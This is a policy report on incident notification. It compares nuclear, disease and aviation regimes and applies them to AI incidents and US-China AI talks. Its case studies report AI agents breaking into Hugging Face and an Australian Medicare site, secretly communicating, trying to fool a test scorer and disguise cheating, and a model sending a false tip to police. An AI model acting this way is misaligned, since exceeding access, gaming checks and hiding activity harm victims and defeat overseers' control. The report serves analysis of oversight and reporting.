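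A manufacturer has an obvious interest in blaming the pilots, but several rules limit its influence. The investigating body must be independent of the aviation authorities and of anyone else who could interfere. The manufacturer may comment on the draft report, but so may the airline, and the countries involved can have unresolved technical objections attached to the final version. Under the current timetable, summarized in *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026) by IATA, the airlines' trade association, comments are due within 30 days, which can be extended to 60, and the final report should be public within twelve months if possible. If the report takes longer, the lead country must publish a statement on each anniversary of the accident. For accidents that attract wide public attention, it should also publish the basic facts within 30 days.

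#### Why the investigation does not assign blame

The sole purpose of an investigation under Annex 13 is to prevent further accidents. Courts and regulators can still punish people, but only in separate proceedings. Investigators must withhold the names of those involved from the public, and may not ordinarily release witness statements, cockpit recordings or their own working opinions for other uses. A national authority can override this protection if it decides the value of disclosure outweighs the likely damage to future investigations.

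ICAO's reasoning is that witnesses may stop talking openly to investigators if their statements are disclosed when safety does not require it. A pilot who misread an instrument, or an engineer who had doubts about a part, has useful information and a good reason to hide it. The protection weakens that reason but doesn't remove it, since a prosecutor may find the same facts by other means.

It works much less well when a government has something to hide. In January 2020, Iranian air defenses shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran denied it for three days and admitted it only after Western leaders had cited intelligence and videos of the missile had spread online. As the country where the crash happened, Iran also led the investigation. Its final report blamed human error by an air defense unit. Ukraine and Canada, which had lost many citizens and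 residents, rejected it as inadequate.

The crash of a China Eastern Airlines Boeing 737 in Guangxi, China, in March 2022, which killed 132 people, is a better test of cooperation between rivals. American investigators joined the Chinese inquiry with advisers from Boeing, and a US government laboratory in Washington helped recover the cockpit recording. Relations between the two governments were poor at the time, so this is good evidence that technical contact under an established rule can continue despite political tension. It is weaker evidence of candor toward the public, because China had still not published a final report three years later.

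### The three designs compared

| | Nuclear accidents | Disease outbreaks | Air accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A release that could affect safety in another state | A listed disease, or "yes" to two of four questions | Death, serious injury, major damage or a missing aircraft; also serious near misses |
| Clock | "Forthwith," with no number of hours | 24 hours after assessment; 24 hours to answer a request for verification | Minimum of delay for the notice; twelve months, if possible, for the final report |
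| Recipient | States at risk and the IAEA | WHO | Countries of registry, operator, design and manufacture, and usually ICAO |
| Outside detection | Radiation monitors often work, but the treaty has no procedure for using their results | WHO can use unofficial reports and must seek verification | Wreckage, radar and missing passengers; several countries hold part of the evidence |
| Protection from blame | None | Limited confidentiality for WHO's informants; none for the government | Separate from the courts, with protected records |
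| Penalty for silence | None; arbitration or a court case if the state has not opted out | None that WHO can impose | None in Annex 13 |

States are more candid in some of these systems than in others, partly because some accidents are harder to hide. An airline cannot conceal that an aircraft is missing, so the countries involved have little to lose by sending a notice. A government can hide a small release of radiation or a few dozen cases of pneumonia, at least for a while. Penalties can't explain the difference in candor, because none of the three systems has a real penalty for silence.

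In all the cases of concealment described here, outsiders had evidence before the national government gave a full account. Sweden found the fallout from Chernobyl, European laboratories found the ruthenium, WHO read about Wuhan on a city website, and foreign intelligence contradicted Iran. The contamination from Chernobyl was heavy and its origin fairly clear, and Moscow admitted the accident within a day of the Swedish alarm. But the evidence about the ruthenium was indirect and the danger small, and Russia conceded very little. Detection seems to work best when other governments can ask a precise question and the suspected government can't plausibly deny the answer.

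The health regulations improve on the nuclear treaty in this respect. A request for verification turns a rumor into an official question with a deadline, and everybody can see whether the government met it. The request still depends on somebody outside the government noticing the event.

The ban on blame addresses the separate problem of getting details from individuals after everyone knows an accident has occurred. Flying has become much safer under these rules, but better aircraft, training and air traffic control also contributed, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from frank witnesses. The manufacturer's role probably matters as much, because its engineers can recognize a fault that local investigators would miss, and the company can correct it in every other aircraft of that type.

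The aviation model is attractive for AI because it combines an official investigation with the developer's own knowledge, but it would not solve the problem of detecting an accident. If a model escaped its controls inside a company's data center, there might be no fallout, missing passengers or sick travelers to alert a foreign government, and the first notice would depend on the company or its staff.

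State control of AI developers would make that notice less likely. The Soviet state owned the reactor at Chernobyl and decided what to tell its neighbors, and the Russian state is in the same position at Mayak. After most air accidents, by contrast, investigators can criticize a manufacturer or an airline without accusing their own government. A government that ran a frontier developer would have to report its own failures, and it would employ most of the people who could contradict it.

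## Passing on news of an AI incident

An AI agent can break into a computer system without anyone noticing for weeks. Two incidents in 2026 tested how well news of such break-ins is passed on. In June, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website, and the government didn't hear about it until September. In July, other agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other AI developers.

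An incident report goes through six steps, and different people hold the facts needed at each.

| Step | What someone has to establish | Who holds the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | That an agent did something nobody asked it to do | The developer's monitoring staff, sometimes the victim |
| Attribution | Whose model it was | Developer and victim, who each have part of the evidence |
| First warning | Roughly what happened and who is at risk | The developer, once it has made the connection |
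| Technical account | What the agents did and why | The developer has their reasoning and actions; the victim has its server records |
| Remedy | How to stop the agents and close the gaps they used | The developer for its model, the victim for its systems, software makers for their products |
| Lessons for others | Whether other developers have the same fault | The developer and any outsiders it lets investigate |

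Governments have few of these facts unless the incident affected one of their own systems, as in Australia, or their own testers were running the agents, as in UK AISI's July 28 incident.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI had signs of trouble well before the attack. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). But the leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not realize how significant this activity was. In its longer technical report, OpenAI adds that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on June 27 and that the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. A duty to report to a government would therefore have helped only if the right people at OpenAI had put these facts together.

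The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and July 13. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on July 16. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to an autonomous agent system, but the company did not know which model the system used. It informed law enforcement and advised its users to replace their access tokens. Its analysts first tried to study the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the material because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The analysts instead ran GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, on their own machines.

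On July 17 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. Two days later, after an internal alert, OpenAI's security staff investigated unusual activity in the company's research systems. On July 20 they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials after the attack, and that the name of an OpenAI server had turned up in its investigation. OpenAI publicly acknowledged its models' role the next day.

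Attribution therefore took nine days from the first break-in and four from the victim's announcement. This was quick, but the agents were meanwhile attacking OpenAI's own research systems, and they continued until July 19. Attribution also depended on direct contact between two companies that already did business with each other. Neither needed a government's permission to compare evidence, and going through a government would probably have slowed them down.

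Hugging Face had closed the flaws in its own systems before it knew who was responsible. OpenAI began stopping the tests on July 19, blocked them completely the next day, and halted all training and use of the main model involved on July 25. It had reported one software flaw much faster, telling the company JFrog on July 6, a day after finding that agents had compromised one of JFrog's products. Software companies have long had a routine for reporting flaws to one another, and OpenAI followed it even though it did not yet understand what its agents were doing.

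### Two accounts of the same attack

The technical account took longer. At a security conference on August 5, OpenAI described the agents' secret communications, and on August 26 it published a 37-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, published a 91-page analysis the same day.

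OpenAI (2026) said in its July announcement that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal the solutions to their test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) later found that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so they could fool it. About 1,200 agents had communicated with one another, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. The difference matters to other developers, because a company that had read only the July announcement might have hidden its test answers better and left the impossible tasks in place. OpenAI's August account also discusses the scorer and the unsolvable tasks.

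OpenAI gave the investigators over a thousand complete records of agents' reasoning and actions, and invited them back twice when they found gaps in the data. But it also set the limits of the inquiry. The three investigators worked at the company for a total of six days, examining a period that OpenAI chose, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. METR could say whether the omissions mattered, and stated that none did except where the report noted them. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a short summary by one of the three, lists how effective OpenAI's safeguards and planned remedies were among the questions they could not study.

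METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. It also admits that while editing the report it kept in mind that harsh treatment might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. The report is therefore good evidence of candor about what the agents did, but much weaker evidence of how well OpenAI responded.

METR has since asked for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with permission to run the models involved and analyze their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR had already documented 44 cases in which developers' agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results.

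### The Medicare breach

The Australian case went much worse. OpenAI had asked an agent, running on an internal model without the usual safeguards, to research public spending on medicine. On June 18, San Francisco time, the agent gained unauthorized access to a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and obtained public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the information "not particularly sensitive."

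Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of messages released to the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally by August 12, after reviewing billions of agent runs. On September 10 it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. The email described what the agent had read, disclosed that it had created a small test file, and offered evidence and a briefing.

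Nobody read the message for almost 36 hours. The agency's staff confirmed the flaw on September 15, rated the impact as low and took the website offline that evening. They also told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber intelligence agency. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about it until September 19. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) reports that the government was not confident it knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave officials a technical briefing on September 22. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public two days later, after a call with Sam Altman.

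Albanese complained that the company had taken "way too long" and had notified Australia in an unacceptable manner. He also wanted to know why the government's own systems had not detected the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

### What a deadline could have changed

The usual figure for OpenAI's delay is 84 days, as in Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. This runs from the American date of the access to the Australian date of the email. The agent gained access in the early morning of June 19, eastern Australian time, so the delay was about 83 days if both dates use the same time zone.

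| Period (Australian dates) | Days | What could have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to OpenAI's internal record, June 19 to August 12 | 54 | Better monitoring by OpenAI or Services Australia |
| Internal record to email, August 12 to September 10 | 29 | A deadline for notifying the victim |
| Email to technical briefing, September 10 to 22 | 12 | A contact point with staff always on duty, and a faster call with OpenAI |

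If OpenAI had followed WHO's timetable for disease outbreaks starting on August 12, with 48 hours to assess the event and another 24 to report it, Australia would have received its warning by August 15. That would have been 26 days earlier, shortening the delay by a little under a third. The timetable wouldn't have shortened the first 54 days, because OpenAI didn't yet know that it had anything to report.

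The 26 days are only an estimate. OpenAI had recorded the breach by August 12 at the latest and may have known earlier, in which case a deadline could have saved more time. But the binding duty to notify WHO sets only the 24-hour limit, which starts when the assessment ends, so a company under the same duty could have spent four weeks on its assessment and still complied. A treaty would also normally bind governments. If OpenAI had three days to tell the US government, which then had three more to tell the Australian government, the warning would have arrived on August 18.

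An earlier warning would have been useful even though the agent had long since left. The flaw stayed open until Services Australia took the website offline in September, and a human attacker could have found it too.

OpenAI isn't the only company to detect incidents late. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* says Anthropic took 72 days to notice that one of its models had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model. The article's writer helped found a security company, so he has a commercial interest in the subject. Still, these delays support the view that a notification deadline would address only part of the problem.

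### Who has to report, and when

Under most existing rules, developers report to a regulator. The safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, adds detail to the AI Act's requirement to report serious incidents "without undue delay." California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which closely follows it, takes effect in January 2027. The US federal government has issued only voluntary guidance.

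| Rule | Trigger | Deadline for the first report | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | A serious incident involving the developer's model | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| California | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an authority such as the police |
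| New York, from 2027 | A critical safety incident | 72 hours after the developer determines that one has occurred | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
| US guidance of October 16, 2026 | A "control incident" or near miss | None | Affected parties, CAISSI and the National Security Agency (NSA) |

If these deadlines had covered the Medicare breach and started on August 12, New York would have had a report by August 15, the EU by August 17 and California by August 27, all well before September 10. The EU code also separates the first notice from the full account, which addresses the Frontier Model Forum's concern about premature analysis. The developer sends updates at least every four weeks while the incident continues, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

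However, California's triggers would probably have excluded the breach. Under the state's law, a loss of control or the theft of a model's weights counts only if it causes death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but no such harm occurred in Australia. The remaining category is a model that deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring, if this happens outside a test meant to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack might qualify, since some agents tried to disguise their cheating from the automatic scorer, but OpenAI's lawyers could reasonably argue that it did not. It is uncertain whether Europe's rules would cover an internal model that the company had never offered there.

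The American guidance, which NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published on October 16, has a much better trigger. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains the guidance's new term, "SI control incident," where SI stands for super intelligence. Such an incident occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set on the task, or the operator's means of overseeing it, whether or not anyone is hurt. The guidance also defines a near miss as an event that presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. By these definitions, what OpenAI's staff saw in late May was at least a near miss, and both later breaches were control incidents.

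"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary told the agent to act. If a criminal hides instructions in a web page and an agent obeys them, the agent counts as instructed under the guidance, so the event falls outside the definition. This distinction makes sense for studying why agents disobey, but the victim needs a warning in either case.

Under the guidance, developers should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, and share timelines and transcripts with the victims' security teams. They should then meet any legal duty to report to CISA or the police, and voluntarily tell CAISSI and the NSA what unsanctioned actions the agent took and why. The agencies also want developers to inform the public as early as feasible where appropriate, according to The Vanguard USA. The guidance sets no specific deadlines. Courts and insurers may eventually treat it as the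 standard of reasonable care, according to National Law Review, but ignoring it now breaks no law. A Senate bill would set a 72-hour limit for reporting security incidents, but only for large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon.

OpenAI set its own deadlines on September 16. According to press reports that an Australian official quoted, it would publish incidents ready for disclosure within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve. But cases that affect someone outside the company go on its "Slow Track," with an initial notice as soon as possible and no fixed deadline. This probably explains why its first six reports left out the Medicare breach. There are good reasons not to publicize a flaw before the victim has fixed it, but they don't justify a delay in telling the victim.

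### Where a report crosses a border

The only warning known to have reached Australia came directly from OpenAI. The Information Age timeline mentions no American agency, and the Australian Signals Directorate learned of the incident from Services Australia. A developer can warn a foreign victim directly without a treaty, provided it knows who the victim is and reaches someone who reads the message.

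Reports to regulators are shared less widely. California's emergency office may pass them to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government, but the law does not list foreign governments. The EU's system operates across member states, and the AI Act allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have a confidentiality agreement. A report sent to the NSA under the voluntary guidance could reach the Australian government through the close partnership between US and Australian intelligence agencies, but only if OpenAI volunteered the report and the NSA decided to share it with an ally.

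Neither kind of report automatically reaches countries the agent hasn't attacked. A statistics agency in Canada might run the same software as Services Australia and need to repair it, but there is no AI equivalent of the IAEA to pass on the notice. The incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September might eventually carry such notices between those two countries. The Frontier Model Forum can send technical warnings to its members, but it told a NIST workshop in May that it takes no part in mandatory incident reporting.

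### Which steps governments could run

Governments are best suited to handling the first warning. They could require notice within three days of discovery, staff a contact point around the clock, and forward each notice to other countries at risk. The first message needs little detail. OpenAI's email to Services Australia described in a few sentences the flaw and what the agent had done with it, which would have been enough information to take the website offline.

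A reporting deadline is of little use if the recipient can't act on the report. The Frontier Model Forum warns against assuming that a duty to report creates the capacity to respond, and the unread email in Australia supports that warning. The expert ranking in *AI Security Priorities* is consistent with this, placing plans for responding to incidents third for cost-effectiveness, ahead of systems for sharing information about them. CAISSI has a small budget and would need more people to handle urgent reports from every American developer.

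Governments would also have to avoid discouraging companies from disclosing incidents. Australia knew about the breach only because OpenAI reported it, and the government then began examining whether the company had committed a crime. That may be justified, but the next developer to find such a breach will have a reason to consult its lawyers before reporting it. Pressure to stay quiet also came from the victim's side. After staff in the minister's office worried that OpenAI might go public first, the security chief at Services Australia said he would ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about the breach without both sides' consent.

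Developers will still do most of the detection, because they run the monitoring and own the records. Governments can require them to keep those records and search them regularly, and can monitor government networks more carefully. A government body could also help with attribution by comparing technical traces from victims with those from developers, which would be useful when the two have no reason to trust each other. Hugging Face and OpenAI managed without such a body, but a Chinese company that found traces of an American model on its servers would have a harder time getting an answer.

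A government seeking a technical account of an incident could have the power to choose the questions and the dates, which METR lacked. It would still need the developer's staff to explain the system, much as crash investigators need the manufacturer's engineers. A state could also order a company to stop a test, but developers and victims would have to carry out most of the remedy. NIST plans a community in which organizations would exchange experience and rehearse incidents to spread the lessons, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. This suits general advice, but the details of a fault in another company's training methods would probably still move faster among developers.

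If the US government controlled OpenAI, its security staff would have needed official permission to send the email to Services Australia, and to compare credentials with Hugging Face on July 20. An incident treaty might be the only way left to pass on a warning, but the government would have to report its own failure, as the Soviet government did after Chernobyl.

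## Official talks between the United States and China

If OpenAI's agent had broken into a Chinese government website instead of an Australian one, officials in Beijing might well have mistaken it for an American attack. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for such cases. The agreement came out of official talks on AI that began in Geneva in May 2024. So far the talks have produced a few short written promises and a larger claim about military AI that is based on statements by American officials.

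### From Geneva to Shenzhen

| Round | Result on AI | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | An exchange of views and complaints | Separate summaries by the two governments |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Written accounts by both governments |
| Beijing, May 2026 | New talks, perhaps only in principle | Press accounts that disagree |
| New York, September 20, 2026 | A first dialogue within the trade talks, and a US proposal on incident notices | A Chinese announcement and American remarks |
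| Washington, late September 2026 | A continuing dialogue and an incident channel | Written statements by both governments |
| Shenzhen, November 19, 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions | American remarks only |

In Geneva, officials from the White House and the State Department met a delegation led by China's foreign ministry. In their summaries of the meeting, the United States raised concerns about Chinese misuse of AI, and China objected to American restrictions on its AI industry. The two sides announced no agreement and no date for another round. Six months later, in Lima, President Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting, but neither offered the other a way to check it.

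Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15, 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) said the two countries would build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability." Press accounts differ on what the leaders settled about AI. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported that they had agreed to new talks on AI safety but had released few details. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, wrote that the leaders discussed an official dialogue but did not formalize it. These accounts could both be accurate if Trump and Xi agreed in principle and left the details to officials. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum of specialists in the two countries' technology ties, called the promise of the newly announced channels uncertain.

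Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on September 20. Bessent said afterwards that the two countries now had an AI dialogue, and that the United States had proposed a system for them to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. China's Commerce Ministry called the meeting the first dialogue on AI within the two countries' trade consultations, according to CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*.

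It helps that Bessent and He already meet regularly and have the authority to make deals. But neither runs an institute that tests AI models, and they discussed AI at the same meetings as tariffs. The ministry called the New York trade talks candid, in-depth and constructive. It used the same three words in November for talks on farm products, so they are very weak evidence of how frank the New York talks were.

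The Washington summit a few days later produced the firmest results. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes a White House fact sheet that announced a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of the technology, a further meeting by November, and a channel for incidents. The Straits Times reported that the Chinese foreign ministry announced the same things in similar terms. According to CBS News, the two governments also said they would speed up work on military crisis communications.

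The White House claimed that the leaders had decided to call the technology "super intelligence," while the Chinese statement still called it AI. This probably makes no practical difference, but it shows the risk of recording an agreement in two separate texts. A similar mismatch over the word "incident" would matter a lot.

### The understanding on military AI

Trump and Xi met again on November 19 in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included this agreement, according to VOA.

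Bessent also described the agreement in several ways. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him referring to "any military decisions," then to "major military actions," and then to not launching a "major military operation" without human involvement. The first phrasing would cover an AI system's choice of a single target. A general could satisfy the last by approving a whole campaign at the start and leaving every later decision to machines. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report, points out that the administration has not explained which of these it means.

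The Chinese account is even vaguer. The state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. Centrum.cz reports that the Chinese foreign ministry's summary did not mention specific limits on military systems. Trump went further than Bessent and announced "joint guardrails." *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026) reports that he also told Fox News both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes."

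The Shenzhen understanding is much broader than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but the evidence for it is weaker. Xi's words are compatible with Bessent's, and China has not publicly contradicted him. But a government that has written nothing down can later claim that it only expressed a general view. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that there are still few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or escalate a war. It would be useful for officials to develop such scenarios together, because they would have to decide where a human must approve an action in each one.

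### The session promised for November

The Washington agreement called for another exchange on AI in November. Bessent said on November 10 that he expected the two sides to discuss testing advanced models before release, keeping human judgment in command, and incident alerts. A week later, the governments had not announced a separate date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). China's public summary did not list Bessent's topics.

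The governments may count the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the promised exchange. However, UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese newspaper report, states that the two sides had confirmed a session for November 27 and were preparing it through the trade consultations. This is a single report, and neither government seems to have published the date. On November 24, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article in a Chinese business publication, still described the next dialogue as set for November. By November 25, there was no public confirmation that a separate session had taken place.

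Recent farm trade talks show that the two governments can set up a working body and report its meetings when they want to. A new working group on agriculture met in Beijing on November 23 and 24, and the Commerce Ministry announced its first talks the next day, according to Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). The group belongs to the Board of Trade, which Trump and Xi agreed to create in May and which began work in late September. The farm group first met six months after that agreement, so a short delay in the AI talks would not be a sign of failure.

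Trump and Xi expect to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. They have to settle tariff cuts and the future of their tariff truce there, which may leave little time for AI. The AI dialogue will look much more serious if the governments have named the people who will run the incident channel and defined its purpose by then.

### The incident channel

| Feature | What officials have announced | What they have left open |
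|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Either government can quickly warn the other of a serious incident involving its own models | Whether a victim can use the channel to ask about a suspected attack |
| Staffing | Nothing | Which agencies answer, and whether technical staff are always on duty |
| Threshold | A "serious" incident; the US proposal referred to threats to national security | Whether a break-in that does little harm counts, or a near miss |
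| Contents | Nothing | Which facts the first warning must contain, and what evidence should follow |
| Follow-up | Nothing | How soon the other side must reply, and whether the two would investigate together |

The experts who have commented on the channel disagree about which incidents would require a warning. Paul Triolo, the consultant who thinks each country first needs its own reporting rules, told VOA that one likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If an American agent did in China what OpenAI's agent did in Australia, Triolo's threshold would require a warning but Chan's probably would not.

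A high threshold spares both governments many embarrassing messages, but they might then not use the channel for years and would find out only in an emergency whether anyone answers it. A low threshold would give the staff regular practice, but would require each government to admit fairly often that its companies had lost control of an agent. Two thresholds may work best, with technical staff exchanging notices about minor break-ins and leaders hearing only about the gravest cases. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, suggests something like the upper level, arguing that both presidents should quickly learn of an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure.

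Bessent describes a channel in which the country whose model caused an incident warns the other. But the victim may notice first, as Hugging Face did. China would then need something more basic, a way to ask the United States whether an American model was responsible and get an answer within a fixed time. The World Health Organization can ask a government about a suspected outbreak, but neither Washington nor Beijing has announced an equivalent for AI.

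Even a quick answer may not convince the victim. Christopher LaRoche warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that it was not attacking deliberately. A government that had ordered an attack would also call it an accident. To be believed, an innocent government might have to hand over records of the agent's reasoning and actions, as OpenAI did for METR. Those records could reveal how an unreleased model works or expose weaknesses in the developer's systems. This is probably the hardest problem in designing the channel, and contact points and a common form would not solve it.

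Chan proposes starting with "selective sharing," including discussion of facts that are already public, and expanding it gradually, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). The two sides could start with OpenAI's published report on the Hugging Face attack and work out what each would have wanted to know, and when. This would reveal no secrets and expose disagreements about the threshold before a crisis.

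Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the channel does not require strategic trust, only an acknowledgment that both countries are vulnerable. That seems right for the first warning, since the sender loses little by giving it once the victim has noticed the break-in. His argument is less convincing for the evidence that would have to follow. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, agreed that the governments could easily set up such a mechanism but questioned whether they would use it effectively. His doubt has some basis, since American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after US planes bombed China's embassy in Belgrade.

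### Which technical subjects rivals can discuss

The talks could cover subjects other than an incident channel, and Bucknall and colleagues offer a way to choose them. For each area of research, they consider whether cooperation could advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information or give one side an opportunity to harm the other. They conclude that shared protocols and verification mechanisms may be suitable areas for rivals to cooperate on. Protocols are agreed procedures, such as the steps for reporting an incident. Verification mechanisms let one side check the other's claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power a developer used to train it.

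The incident channel does well by these criteria, because a list of contacts and a form for the first warning would not help anyone build a better model. Research on verification is also fairly safe, but installing the resulting tools is riskier, because a device that measures activity in a rival's data center could also be used for spying.

Tests of dangerous capabilities are much less suitable because the correct answers to questions about biological weapons could help someone build one. The methods that get the best hacking performance out of a model could also help either country's military.

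At a Brookings event in October, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace proposed subjects that fall between these extremes, including how to evaluate the risk of losing control of a model, how to test models that behave differently when they recognize a test, and how to build sandboxes (isolated test environments) that models can't escape. These problems affect developers in both countries, and UK AISI's July incident showed that they affect government testers too.

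The same subject can be safe or unsafe to discuss depending on the level of detail. Sharing general principles for sandboxes would mostly make a rival's tests safer, which benefits everyone, but sharing a list of the flaws in a working sandbox would help an attacker.

American officials could safely carry out Bessent's plan to exchange "best practices" for testing models before release. The Network has already published its guide to automated testing, so they would reveal nothing new by going through it with Chinese officials. But a discussion of public documents would have little technical depth. It would mainly help show which of these practices each country's developers follow, and perhaps persuade the two governments to require some of them. In his Caixin article, Gilad Abiri proposes that the dialogue next address what developers must do before releasing a model. Each country could set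 such requirements under its own law without sharing models or tests.

Formal limits on AI seem out of reach for now. James Andrew Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, said at the Brookings event that arms control was not a suitable framework. He argued that the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data that such negotiations need, so standards, principles and guidelines are more realistic. Chan also considers a treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

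### What the two governments want

American officials mostly describe the talks as a way to manage risk while staying ahead. Bessent said that the United States "must stay ahead" and that keeping humans in military decisions had nothing to do with competition. In the same interview, he claimed that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models. This is wrong as a general claim, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. It would also be awkward to defend in a channel meant for reporting accidents by American models too.

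Some former officials see the talks partly as a source of intelligence. Jeannette Chu, once the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, said in July that dialogue gives Washington "visibility into where China is going" with AI. Chow reports that she added that a country that cuts itself off can no longer understand the other's vulnerabilities, let alone exploit them. This argument may help persuade skeptics in Washington, but Chinese officials can read it too, and it gives them a reason to disclose as little as possible.

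Chinese leaders put more emphasis on cooperation and equal treatment. Xi told Trump in Washington that the two countries may compete but can cooperate even more, and called for joint efforts against the misuse of AI. China Daily's *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), an editorial published a week before Shenzhen, accused the United States of contradicting itself by promoting AI cooperation while restricting high-technology exports to China. According to Asia Times (2026), some other commentators argued before the Washington summit that the Trump administration wanted talks because it feared that Beijing was gaining an advantage. They pointed to the AI partnerships China had formed with 28 nations in July.

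The export dispute limits what the talks can achieve. On November 16, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad. Beijing objects to safety measures that would also keep it from catching up. Chinese officials would therefore see an American proposal to limit computing power on safety grounds as another export control, even if the Americans proposing it were sincere.

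The narrowing gap between Chinese and American AI models could help or hurt the talks. China Daily cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models trailed their American rivals by about 3 percent on benchmark scores in early October, down from 9 percent in May. Benchmark scores are a rough measure, but a smaller gap means each side has less to lose by sharing a safety method. However, Chan told AFP that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more room to approve the talks. If so, Trump may become less willing to talk as China catches up.

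### Contact between companies

American and Chinese developers have very little direct contact on safety. The best-known private meetings took place in Geneva in 2023. The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had discussed AI risks there with experts from Tsinghua University and other state-backed Chinese institutions. The large Chinese technology companies did not take part, so even these meetings were closer to an expert channel than to an exchange between rival developers.

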